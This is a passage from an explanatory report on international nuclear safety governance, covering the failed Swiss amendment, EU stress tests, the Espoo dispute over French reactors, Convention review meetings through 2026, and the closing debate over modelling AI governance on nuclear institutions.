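In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending Article 18, which covers how plants are designed and built. The amendment would have added the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding a release that contaminated land outside the plant for a long time. Governments would also have had to apply this objective when identifying and making appropriate improvements to existing plants.

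For new reactors, most governments had no objection in principle. Designers were already trying to contain molten fuel after a severe accident. The American AP1000 holds it inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside the vessel. Adding comparable protection to a reactor from the 1970s can be extremely expensive or impossible.

It is debatable how much the amendment would have required of such a reactor. Hibbs described it as setting specific targets that both old and new plants would have to meet, and opponents feared having to close plants that could not. But the Swiss text tied the objective to "appropriate" improvements, so a government could have argued, as it can under Article 6, that a very expensive change was not appropriate. On this reading, the amendment would mainly have changed what governments had to explain. Japan,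 for example, had no legal rules for severe accidents before Fukushima, so it would have had trouble showing that it was applying the objective.

### Who opposed it, and why

The United States led the opposition, mainly because of the cost to existing plants. Hibbs traced the disagreement to different approaches to old reactors. European regulators had for years made companies keep upgrading their plants, and the companies could afford it because they sold electricity in highly regulated markets with little competition. American plants faced more competition, and their owners made fewer expensive design changes and relied more on cheaper measures that the industry and its regulators considered effective. American experts acknowledged that many units might have to close if the treaty required major rebuilding.

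Some European companies also feared that their own governments would not recognise the differences between old and new designs. Companies that sell reactors lobbied their governments so that the new requirements would not exclude their technology or favour a competitor's. The amendment stated an objective but not how a plant should meet it, so the parties would have had to settle those details after adopting it.

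Opponents also argued that an amendment would take too long to have any effect. It needed votes from two-thirds of the parties (52 of 77) and then ratification by three-quarters of them (58). The European Union's 28 member states could not have reached either number without support from many other countries. Hibbs pointed to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, whose parties had adopted an amendment in 2005 that was still not in force ten years later. It took effect in 2016.

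Even then, the Swiss amendment would have bound only the parties that ratified it. Some parties would have answered for the new objective and others only for the old text, so a Country Group that included both would have had to judge its members by different rules.

The objection about cost was serious, but the one about two classes was weaker, because countries already had very different standards and the amendment would only have made some of the differences visible. It could even have helped reviewers by letting them ask a government why it had not ratified. Slow ratification was a problem but a poor reason to do nothing, since the parties could have followed the new objective voluntarily while they waited. The more practical worry was that a bitter vote would drive important nuclear countries away from the treaty. Supporters of the existing approach warned that some of these countries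 would not take part in an arrangement with binding technical requirements.

### The Vienna Declaration

The parties debated the amendment at their Review Meeting in spring 2014, could not agree on it, and sent it to a diplomatic conference. Opponents used the months before the conference to build support for a non-binding statement. When the conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, the parties concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It has three principles:

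- **New plants.** Designers, builders and those who choose the sites should aim to prevent accidents. If one happens, the plant should avoid early releases of radioactive material and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
- **Existing plants.** Countries should assess them regularly throughout their lives to find improvements that serve the same objective, and should make the "reasonably practicable or achievable" ones in a timely manner.
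- **National rules.** These should take into account the relevant IAEA safety standards and, where appropriate, good practices from the Review Meetings.

The parties kept most of the Swiss proposal, including an objective for old plants, but made it a political commitment, so a government that ignores it does not break the treaty. Hibbs writes that the French regulator, which had supported the amendment, was disappointed that the parties' legal duties had not become stronger.

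The declaration had some advantages over an amendment. It applied at once and covered the United States and the other parties that would not have ratified the Swiss text. The parties also agreed to describe in their National Reports how they applied the principles, so other governments could question them about it. For instance, France's report for the 2026 meeting, published by the French regulator (now called ASNR), has a section on the subject (ASNR, 2026). The parties reaffirmed the declaration at that meeting.

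The commitment on national rules may matter most in the long run, because reviewers can quote it when they ask a country to justify departing from the IAEA's standards. For existing plants, however, each government still decides what is reasonably practicable, a discretion that Switzerland had tried to narrow.

### The European stress tests

The European Union moved faster. In late March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, its leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the Union. The tests covered what had gone wrong in Japan. Each operator had to work out how much more severe an earthquake or flood its plant could survive than the one it was designed for, and what would happen if the plant lost all electrical power or its source of cooling water. It also had to describe how its staff would protect the containment and manage a severe accident.

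The national regulators reviewed the operators' answers, and teams of experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports and visited plants. Burns counted 152 reactors in the programme, with 132 in the Union, 15 in Ukraine and five in Switzerland. The European regulators' group, ENSREG, published the results in April 2012, before the Convention's Extraordinary Meeting began. Reviewers had examined about a third of the world's reactors in roughly a year and asked about individual plants, which the Convention's reviews do not do.

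The tests found weaknesses at nearly every plant. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that 54 reactors lacked earthquake risk calculations that met current standards, and 62 lacked flood risk calculations that did. It estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor.

The Union had no specific legal power to impose the tests. National regulators agreed to them because their governments were under great public pressure, and two non-members, Switzerland and Ukraine, also joined. National regulators also decided which improvements to order. The tests show that detailed, public peer review is possible without a new treaty, at least when the public has recently been badly frightened. Sustaining it after the fear faded was harder, and the Union used legislation to do so.

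### The 2014 directive

In 2009 the European Union adopted a directive on nuclear safety, which every member state had to put into its national legislation. It required governments to invite foreign experts to review their regulators at least every ten years. The Union adopted a stricter version in July 2014, while the Convention's parties were still preparing for their conference on the Swiss amendment.

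The new directive's safety objective is much like the Swiss one. Plants should prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid both early releases that leave no time for emergency measures and large releases that require protective measures with no clear limit in area or time. The objective applies in full to plants first licensed for construction after August 2014. For older plants it is a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements, so the Union, too, did not require every old reactor to match a new one. Operators must reassess the safety of each plant at least every ten years, under the regulator's control.

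European governments could therefore support the Swiss amendment with little extra burden, because they had already accepted most of its content among themselves. Downs and his colleagues described this pattern, in which states readily accept rules they already follow. The European governments' arguments had little effect on Washington partly because the United States would have had to change far more.

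Regulators in western Europe worked out what the general wording should mean in practice. In 2014 their association, WENRA, published 342 reference levels for existing reactors, revised to take account of Fukushima, according to *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023) by Joint Project, a network of European environmental groups. One reference level requires a plant's operator to analyse accidents more severe than those in its original design to find further improvements.

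### What the topical reviews found

The directive also requires the member states to examine one technical subject together at least every six years. National regulators assess their own country's plants, experts from other countries review the assessments, and each country then follows up on the findings. According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, the first review, from 2016 to 2018, covered ageing reactors, and the second, from 2021 to 2025, covered fire protection. A third will run from 2027 to 2031.

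Nineteen countries took part in the review of ageing, including Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Reviewers, other experts and members of the public submitted more than 2,300 questions, or about 120 per country on ageing alone. In its latest review under the Convention, where only governments could ask questions, Switzerland received 101 about its entire safety system.

The reviewers found no major deficiencies in how countries managed ageing at nuclear power plants, but they found that countries supervised ageing at research reactors less systematically. The Convention's reviews could not have identified this weakness because the treaty does not cover research reactors.

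They also compared each country with an "expected level of performance" and issued specific findings for each. The French regulator, ASNR, responded to each finding for France in a published national action plan. One finding was that the power company EDF could take better account of the features of each site and reactor in its ageing programmes. The regulator's closure report, ASN (2021), lists each finding with the planned action and its status. Anyone can therefore see what foreign experts told France about its reactors and what France did in response. Under the Convention, the public would learn this only if the French government chose to publish it.

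Topical reviews, however, cover narrow subjects, so a review of ageing or fire protection will not reveal that a regulator is too close to the industry. In the first review, experts also worked mainly from documents that the national regulators had based on the operators' own assessments, so they could easily have missed an error that both the operator and the regulator had overlooked.

### A treaty with a committee that can find a breach

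A third set of rules concerns what a country owes its neighbours before it approves a risky project. States adopted the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, or Espoo Convention, in Espoo, Finland, in 1991. Its members must assess the environmental effects of certain activities at the planning stage, and must notify and consult other countries that those activities could significantly harm. It has been in force since 1997 and has 45 parties, including the European Union, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (Espoo Convention)*.

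These duties resemble those in Article 17 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the Espoo Convention also has an Implementation Committee, which the nuclear treaty lacks. The committee examines possible breaches, including cases that campaigners raise, and can find that a named state has broken the rules. The parties then decide at their regular meeting whether to endorse the finding.

The treaty clearly applies to new nuclear plants, but the parties have argued for years over whether a decision to keep an old reactor running counts as a new project. The Irish government told its parliament that the parties took up the issue in 2014 and set up a working group in 2017 to draft guidance (Oireachtas (2019)). They adopted the guidance in 2020. France is a particularly difficult case because its operating licences have no end date. Instead, the regulator reviews each reactor every ten years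 and sets conditions for continuing. A French official can therefore describe the fourth review as routine supervision, while a neighbouring country may see it as a decision to run a 40-year-old reactor for another ten years.

### The dispute over French reactors

Italy asked France for a cross-border consultation on plans to run older French reactors beyond 40 years. In February 2021 the French regulator set general conditions for the extension, and that April Greenpeace's Italian branch complained that France had not replied to Italy. Greenpeace's French branch was meanwhile sharing its own concerns with the Implementation Committee. *The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants* (Italy's Practice, 2022) found no French reply to the Italian request.

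In June 2023 the regulator approved the extension for the first reactor at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, without a cross-border assessment. It announced the decision only in August. In November 2025 the committee found France in breach of the Espoo Convention, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The convention's parties still had to confirm the finding and were due to consider it in Geneva between 1 and 4 December 2026.

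Campaigners from Germany, Switzerland and Luxembourg warned on 23 November that France intended to block it. Their press release, .ausgestrahlt's *Espoo-Konvention auf dem Prüfstand*, called on the other governments to confirm the violation. Janzing's *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1* (2026) reported their view that the case would set a precedent. An English version of the release, nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), said the committee had so far identified 13 other French extensions that did not comply with the rules. There were similar complaints against Switzerland's Leibstadt plant and two plants in Ukraine. These claims come from committed opponents of nuclear power, but they indicate how much France and other governments had at stake.

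Governments have resisted the committee before. At their 2017 meeting in Minsk, the parties set up the working group on life extensions but put off the rulings on compliance. Seman (2017), an energy campaigner, reported that there was evidence that several governments were in breach. Seman also reported that the meeting ended without endorsing any decision, which can't be quite right given the new working group. In 2019 the parties found that Belarus had broken the treaty over its Ostrovets plant, near the Lithuanian border, but Belarus still started the reactor the following year.

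The European Union usually supports the treaty strongly, but it has also objected when a finding affected one of its members. The committee criticised Poland for building a border barrier through the Białowieża Forest. In June 2026 the Union and its member states restated their support for Poland's border defences and argued that a security exception in the treaty covered such projects (Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026)).

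Pressure on France may still have had some effect. By June 2026, France had put six old reactors through environmental assessments, including two at Tricastin, according to Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026). It notified other countries of its plans for Tricastin 3 and 4, and Environment Agency Austria gave a detailed expert response in *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026). The agency did the same for two reactors at Dampierre in *Dampierre 3&4 LTO* (2026). Italy had received no such opportunity to respond before the 2021 decision.

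European Union law also requires environmental assessments, so they cannot be credited to the Espoo Convention alone. In 2019 the Union's Court of Justice ruled that Belgium should have carried one out before extending the lives of two reactors at Doel. Joint Project complained that, in its new assessments, France had not examined any alternatives to running the reactors. It also asked for calculations of how radioactive material from the worst possible accident would spread across Europe.

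### How the three designs compare

| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | European Union rules | Espoo Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report on every obligation and attend the Review Meeting | Reassess each plant and invite a review of the regulator at least every ten years; join topical reviews | Assess a project's cross-border effects, then notify and consult affected countries |
| Access | Documents and a presentation; visits only if the government invites them | Visits to the regulator that the government must invite; documents on particular plants | Environmental documents for affected governments and their public |
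| Publicity | Confidential debates; each country decides whether to publish its review | Published findings and action plans for named countries | Published findings against named countries |
| Consequence | Sharper questions and a repeated finding | Court action and possible fines for breaking the directive | A formal finding of breach if the parties endorse it, but no fines |

The European Union has the strongest means of enforcement, which it already had for its other laws. The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking any European law, and governments usually comply because they want the other benefits of membership. The court enforces the duty to hold a review and follow the directive, but it does not make every piece of technical advice from foreign experts binding. France could in principle have disagreed with a finding about its ageing programmes and explained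 why.

Of the three, the Espoo Convention gives outsiders the most voice. Greenpeace helped to start a case against France after a neighbouring government had failed to get an answer. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it could not have submitted a question. But the Espoo rules cover only procedure, so France could correct its breach by assessing the risks of Tricastin, consulting its neighbours and then deciding to keep the reactor running as before.

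Both stricter systems cover far fewer nuclear countries. China, India, Russia and the United States together have about half the world's reactors, and none belongs to the European Union or is a party to the Espoo Convention. Countries outside the region of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, such as China and India, cannot join the Espoo Convention. Its parties agreed in 2001 to let them in, but in June 2026 the Council of the European Union was still urging Armenia and the United Kingdom to ratify the necessary amendment.

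## More members, uneven participation and an occupied plant, 2017 to 2026

The Convention is still the main place where the large nuclear countries outside the stricter European systems have to answer other governments' questions about reactor safety. After the Swiss amendment failed in 2015, the parties left the treaty's obligations unchanged and worked on how they review one another. From 2022 they also had to deal with one member's army occupying another member's nuclear plant.

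### Publication by default, then a six-year gap

Ramzi Jammal, a senior Canadian regulator, presided over the seventh Review Meeting in spring 2017. His main aims were more participation and more transparency, according to World Nuclear News' *Global nuclear safety meeting under way*. After the meeting, the IAEA for the first time posted every National Report unless a government objected. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017) reported Jammal's announcement in July that the full set was online. The parties also, for the first time, let countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attend the public sessions, according to the president's report published by the Canadian regulator, CNSC.

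The next meeting was due to open on 23 March 2020. Governments had already exchanged their reports and written questions when the pandemic forced them to call it off. They combined it with the following review in a joint meeting in March 2023. The six-year gap between meetings was twice what the treaty allows. A country that received a Challenge in 2017 still had to write about it, but did not have to discuss it in front of a Country Group until 2023.

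The IAEA had studied videoconferencing for the group sessions and found it technically feasible but a risk to confidentiality. In 2023 the parties decided to keep the sessions closed and in person, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's Summary Report for that year. This may protect frank discussion, but a regulator that can't afford to send people to Vienna can't follow the sessions.

Attendance in 2023 was the highest so far, at 81 of 91 parties. The IAEA's *Review Meeting of Convention on Nuclear Safety Identifies Shared Priorities* (2023) reports ten new members since 2017. Each new member adds a report to read and usually a presentation to fit into the same week. The parties therefore accepted a Canadian proposal, backed by France and the United Kingdom, for a working group on keeping the reviews effective and efficient. At their third Extraordinary Meeting, they adopted the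 current random draw for Country Groups, shorter sessions, and checklists for awarding commendations. In 2026, most sessions finished on time.

### Who took part in 2026

The Convention had 98 parties by April 2026. The seven newest were Egypt, El Salvador, Iraq, Liberia, Mongolia, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe. Iran, which started its Bushehr reactor after GAO's study, had still not joined.

Eighty-seven parties, or 89 per cent, attended the tenth Review Meeting, the same rate as in 2023. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's Summary Report names those that fell short, so participation can be examined separately for the 37 parties that have nuclear plants (running, under construction or permanently shut) and the 61 that have none.

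| 2026 review | All 98 parties | 37 with plants | 61 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not attend | 11 (11%) | 0 | 11 (18%) |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 (8%) | 0 | 8 (13%) |
| Sent no National Report | 13 (13%) | 0 | 13 (21%) |
| Sent the report late | 11 (11%) | 1 (3%) | 10 (16%) |
| Asked no written questions | 33 (34%) | 2 (5%) | 31 (51%) |

Every party with a nuclear plant therefore reported, attended and gave a presentation. That is a considerable achievement for a treaty without penalties, although Russia's report caused a dispute. The one late report in the middle column was China's, so other regulators had less time to read about one of the world's largest nuclear programmes. The two parties that asked no questions were Mexico and Kazakhstan, whose only power reactor has closed.

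It matters much less when a country without reactors is absent, because it has no plant that could contaminate its neighbours. But such a country may be near another country's reactor, and by staying away it misses the chance to ask about it. It may also be planning a plant, in which case foreign experts at the review could have helped it set up a regulator early.

Bangladesh is a more worrying case than any of the absentees. It was building its first nuclear plant during the last two reviews. In 2023 it did not attend its own Country Group session. In 2026 it submitted a report and gave a presentation but did not answer the written questions from other members. Lebanon and Tunisia also failed to answer theirs, but neither has a nuclear plant.

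Overall, governments wrote 5,481 questions, of which 79 (1.4 per cent) went unanswered, almost exactly the same rate as in 2023. Countries answered another 156 late. These figures do not measure the quality of the answers. In 2023 the parties complained that some answers that arrived on time had no technical substance, but they did not publish how many.

A few dozen well-staffed regulators do most of the reviewing. The 65 parties that sent questions wrote an average of 84 each, and Ukraine wrote 276 while at war. France sent questions or comments to more than 80 countries and received over 240 questions, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

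Being named in the Summary Report seems to have a limited effect on governments that send no report. Of the eight countries that sent no report for the 2023 meeting, Bahrain, Morocco and Nigeria sent one in 2026, two of them late. Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Congo and Libya again sent nothing. Libya had also missed the 2020 round, but it attended the 2023 and 2026 meetings. In 2026 the parties noted that a "relatively high number" of members had only partly met their review obligations, as the presidents of the two previous meetings had found. The parties asked the IAEA to keep offering training.

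### Four commendations for every Suggestion

In 2026, the Country Groups recorded 229 commendations (22 Good Practices and 207 Areas of Good Performance) and 57 Suggestions. Seventy-nine parties gave presentations, so at least 22 received no Suggestions.

France's results are a fair illustration. Its group awarded it one Good Practice, for the industry's plan to recruit and train enough people, and nine Areas of Good Performance, including one for its commitment to hosting OSART missions. The group also identified two issues: the regulator, ASNR, has to examine several applications for new reactors at once, and it has to take a position on running existing reactors beyond 60 years. Both issues are large and expensive, but ASNR would presumably have faced them without foreign advice.

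The groups also recorded 164 Challenges. A Challenge can be a difficult task that a country has set itself, so a long list of them does not mean the reviewers were severe. If Challenges are counted as criticism, they and the Suggestions total 221, nearly as many as the commendations.

Between 2023 and 2026, Challenges fell from 201 to 164 and Suggestions from 61 to 57, although the treaty had gained members. The decline could mean that countries solved some of their problems, that shorter sessions gave reviewers less time to find them, or that the groups became more lenient.

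### Who may report on Zaporizhzhia?

The Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine has six reactors, and Russian forces have controlled it since soon after the invasion of February 2022. Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site. It has ordered that all the reactors stay in cold shutdown, and the IAEA recommends the same. Dalton (2026), in *Russia’s Nuclear Regulator Issues 10-Year Operating Licence For Zaporizhzhia-2*, reported that Russia's regulator had licensed unit 2 to run for another ten years, despite Ukraine's shutdown order.

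The parties first considered the war at their joint meeting in 2023, where they agreed on a Summary Report. The Czech regulator SÚJB, whose head presided, describes the adoption as unanimous and a great success in *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023). But 41 parties, including Czechia and the United States, also issued CNSC's *Joint Statement* (2023), regretting that the Summary Report did not accurately reflect what they had discussed. They wrote that every Country Group had discussed the danger that Russia's invasion posed to nuclear safety. The Summary Report mentions "the situation in Ukraine" and states that one unnamed party could only partly meet its commitments because of armed conflict, but it does not mention the seizure of the plant or who seized it. The wording is probably this limited because Russia also had to accept it.

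For the 2026 review Russia went further and claimed in its own National Report that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. Euratom, 26 European Union countries and eleven others rejected this in a written statement to the meeting at the IAEA. Article 4 requires each party to carry out the treaty through its own national law, and the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argues most directly that only Ukraine may therefore report on Zaporizhzhia. It adds that a report from a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant is not credible and undermines the whole review.

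This reading fits the treaty, which covers the plants under each party's jurisdiction. Seizing a plant by force does not give a state lawful jurisdiction over it, and the IAEA consistently treats Zaporizhzhia as Ukrainian. If the parties had accepted the Russian report, they would have helped legitimise the seizure.

The review depends on an honest self-assessment, which neither Ukraine nor Russia can provide for this plant. Ukraine has the right to report but lacks the facts. UNN's *Ukraine does not have complete information about the situation* summarises the Ukrainian regulator's account of 2024, which said that it could not properly investigate incidents at the plant because its only source was limited reporting by the IAEA. Russia has much better information, but a government that questions Russia under the Convention about the plant's pumps or staffing risks appearing to accept Russia's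 claim.

The other parties could therefore do little beyond putting their views on record. Ukraine told them that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation. The joint statement listed ten articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out, including those on inspection, the operator's responsibility, staffing and emergency plans. Two weeks before the meeting, the regulators' associations ENSREG and WENRA had made a similar accusation in their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026). But the meeting made no finding against Russia and had no procedure for making one.

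The governments again reached consensus on the Summary Report in 2026, although ASNR described the negotiation as lively, with much of it about Ukraine and the governments holding opposing positions. The new text is clearer than the old one in attributing the unnamed party's difficulty to "loss of control" of an installation, but vaguer on armed conflict, where it no longer mentions Ukraine. Zaporizhzhia appears only as an abbreviation in a footnote, though the European governments welcomed even that. The footnote records that some parties made "disagreeing statements" about who should report on the plant and refers the reader to the president's separate report.

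The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had asked the delegates to concentrate on technical matters and take geopolitical disputes elsewhere. There is a case for this, since Russia operates a large nuclear industry and a vote to condemn it might have ended its participation without returning the plant. But whether a regulator can enter the plant it supervises is a technical matter under Articles 7 and 8, and one of the most basic in the treaty.

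The practical work goes on outside the Convention. IAEA experts stationed at Zaporizhzhia can see and report at least some of what Ukraine's inspectors cannot see. Grossi led a delegation to Kaliningrad in July 2026 for a thirteenth round of talks with Russia about the plant, according to the Russian industry outlet Atom Media's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026). Neither the experts' presence nor the talks have returned the plant to Ukraine. Russia's regulator, Rostechnadzor, was also preparing to host an IRRS mission in the last quarter of 2026.

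The United States signed the critical statement of 2023 but did not join the European one in 2026. This is weak evidence that its position changed, because Australia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did not join the 2026 statement either, and the United Kingdom made an equally strong statement of its own.

### A test of frankness towards the United States

Zaporizhzhia is an extreme case. A more ordinary test of peer pressure is whether governments will question a powerful member about its regulator's independence. They had an opportunity to question the United States about this in 2025.

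In May of that year President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, including a wholesale revision of its rules, a reorganisation to speed up licensing, and fixed deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that the White House leads the revision and that officials of the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, sit on the board that steers it. E&E News' *‘Not under attack’*, which covers a congressional hearing, reports that the president also removed a Democratic commissioner in June 2025 and required White House review of the NRC's draft rules.

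These changes bear on Article 8, the rule on separating regulators from promoters. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American group that considers reform of the NRC essential, has pointed out that the Convention reflects the NRC's separation from the Department of Energy. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. In his view, soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He has a point, because a slow regulator is not necessarily a careful one, and an elected government may reasonably set deadlines. The removal of a commissioner is harder to defend on these grounds, since it gives the others a reason to avoid displeasing the president.

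The other parties could have drawn questions from *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC finished in August 2025. It states that commissioners can be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A foreign regulator who followed the news could have asked which of these grounds applied to the removal in June. The NRC also listed its sections on independence and its mission as updated. The mission now includes "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology through efficient licensing.

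The public record does not show whether anyone asked. The NRC has usually published its replies to other governments' questions. It released those for the previous review, *Answers to Questions From the Peer Review By Contracting Parties*, in February 2024, eleven months after the 2023 meeting. As of July 2026, the agency's list, *The United States of America National Report*, contained no replies for the latest review. If the NRC takes as long this time, they will appear around March 2027. The American government could also release its Country Review Report, which would contain any finding on the subject.

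The Summary Report doesn't settle the matter either. In 2023 the parties included a reminder about the effective separation of regulators from promoters of nuclear energy. In 2026 they mentioned regulatory independence only in connection with stable funding. They may have been reluctant to offend Washington, or they may have chosen to cover different topics.

Two facts suggest that someone raised the issue. A Country Group asked the Netherlands in 2011 about a minister with two roles, and the NRC's latest report refers to a Challenge that earlier reviewers gave the United States. But most members of the group that included the United States and Switzerland sent no written questions, and the United States could have blocked any finding.

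So far, the review has not shown whether it can be frank with a powerful state on this subject. Congress's questioning was easier to follow. At the hearing, Representative Rob Menendez publicly asked all five commissioners whether attacks on the NRC's independence and cuts to its staff were undermining confidence in nuclear safety.

### The planned survey

The parties have asked the president and vice-presidents of the 2026 meeting to survey members on how well the Convention's processes work, particularly the latest changes. They will also consider which kinds of reactor the treaty should cover. France, Japan and Canada raised this question because companies are developing new designs. The present definition excludes a reactor on a barge, for example.

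A survey also followed an earlier round of changes. The parties asked for it in 2017, the president carried it out in 2020, and members later saw no need to repeat it for the joint meeting. The new survey should help to explain why Country Groups still judge similar achievements differently, and to show whether the shorter sessions left enough time for questions.

The survey will be less useful for judging safety if its questions cover only procedure. GAO's 2009 questionnaire already established that members like the reviews. It would be more informative to ask each regulator to name a plant modification, new law or staff increase that it would not have obtained without the review, and to ask those that stayed away or sent no questions why.

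## Proposals to borrow nuclear institutions for AI, from 2023

People proposing ways to govern advanced AI internationally have often borrowed from the nuclear field, but seldom from the Convention. Most had in mind the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, who look for diverted nuclear material, not unsafe reactors. Fewer drew on the agency's safety work, and hardly any on the Convention's meetings, where governments question one another.

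### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

*Governance of Superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, called for an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. By early July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had made a similar proposal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the Pope and several academics, companies and states as others who made such proposals, but notes that nobody developed the idea in any detail at the time.

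The proposals varied, as Wasil (2024) observed in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, but they usually described a body that would set safety standards, monitor whether developers met them and spread the benefits of AI worldwide. Some people wanted it to track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. These proposals gave the new body the aims of the IAEA's safety work and the powers of its safeguards inspectors. Governments had refused that combination for reactors when they negotiated the Convention.

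### What scholars have borrowed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history, strategy or regulation to draw lessons for AI. Some examine the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control atomic energy, and others examine deterrence and arms races. The rest either propose international institutions or apply nuclear experience to domestic regulation.

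The IAEA is the most popular model for international AI institutions. Hatz cites ten works that discuss it, and most such analyses also stress its limits. They note that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, that private companies do most AI development, and that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

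Reactor safety appears mainly in the work on domestic regulation. This work covers agencies such as the NRC, how the nuclear industry reports incidents, and who pays for the damage after an accident. Some papers call for AI developers to show in advance that their risks stay below set limits.

In Hatz's account, scholars mostly look to nuclear safety for national rules and to safeguards or arms control for international ones. She does not mention peer review or the Convention, which connects the two levels. This may be partly because the search terms she lists include "IAEA", "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but not "nuclear safety", so she could have missed work on the subject.

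The closest study in her review is Ding's, which examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Experts reviewing a foreign AI regulator would face the same difficulty if they needed to see how a company protects its models.

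Another exception is *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024), in which Cha draws on the IAEA's regulatory practices for nuclear safety to ask what rules AI needs as it advances and spreads worldwide. Cha does not treat the two technologies as alike. Hatz lists the article among those that identify useful functions in the IAEA, but also cites it on the difficulty of controlling software and the dominance of private industry. The IAEA's standards are only recommendations, so an AI version of them would leave responsibility with each government. Cha's comparison is therefore closer to the Convention than most calls for an "IAEA for AI" are, although common standards alone do not make governments answer for how they apply them.

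The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, mentions the Convention and its peer reviews only in a footnote on capacity building. Under the heading of nuclear safety, the report praises the IAEA for combining "rigorous inspections" with technical assistance, but its footnote on inspections cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which concerns weapons.

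### Whether inspectors could check AI

Five weeks after OpenAI's post, the think tank Chatham House published a rebuttal, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). Afina and Lewis argued that IAEA inspections succeed because nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose measurable traces let inspectors find even tiny amounts. AI is mainly software with countless ordinary uses, and openly released models make it harder still to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at that time of a catastrophic risk from AI, and they worried that the nuclear comparison distracted people from existing harms to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups.

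They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with products released in stages after audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they suggested a body that would gather evidence, like the UN's climate panel, or one that would regularly revise its standards and rules, like the International Telecommunication Union.

The technical objection that AI is intangible is much weaker against peer review than against safeguards inspections. A Country Group asks whether a nuclear regulator has enough staff and independence, and it could ask the same about an AI regulator. Reviewers would still need to know what good AI regulation looks like.

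Belfield replied to the technical objection that although a trained model may be intangible, training one takes expensive chips, large data centres and a great deal of electricity. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

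Belfield concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce the need for computing power or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. Another limitation is that inspectors who count chips would learn how large a training run is, but not whether the resulting model is safe.

Wasil asked what happens after inspectors find a violation. In the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors established that Iran had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could not punish Iran, so it reported the case to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew two years later, which substantially weakened the deal.

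The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has stronger powers, including inspections at 12 hours' notice, but it has faced the same obstacle. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

Wasil still considers inspectors worth having, because they give governments information that all sides can trust. Wasil expects countries to comply more at some times than at others, and thinks an agreement may hold for only 10, 30 or 50 years while scientists work out how to build advanced AI safely. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues by contrast that no major power will agree in advance to limit its own AI while its rivals keep developing theirs, though it accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses.

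Wasil's examples all concern weapons and involve neither national responsibility for safety nor peer review. They are still relevant to the Convention, which critics fault for having no penalties, because an inspection agency also depends on the major powers to respond once it has found a breach. But the agency can formally establish the breach, which the Convention's parties could not do in the case of Zaporizhzhia.

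### Certifying governments instead of companies

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, pointed out that few of the early proposals explained how an AI treaty would work. They examined one possible design, a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and later fill in the details in protocols. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. The negotiators of the Convention on Nuclear Safety had turned down a similar design.

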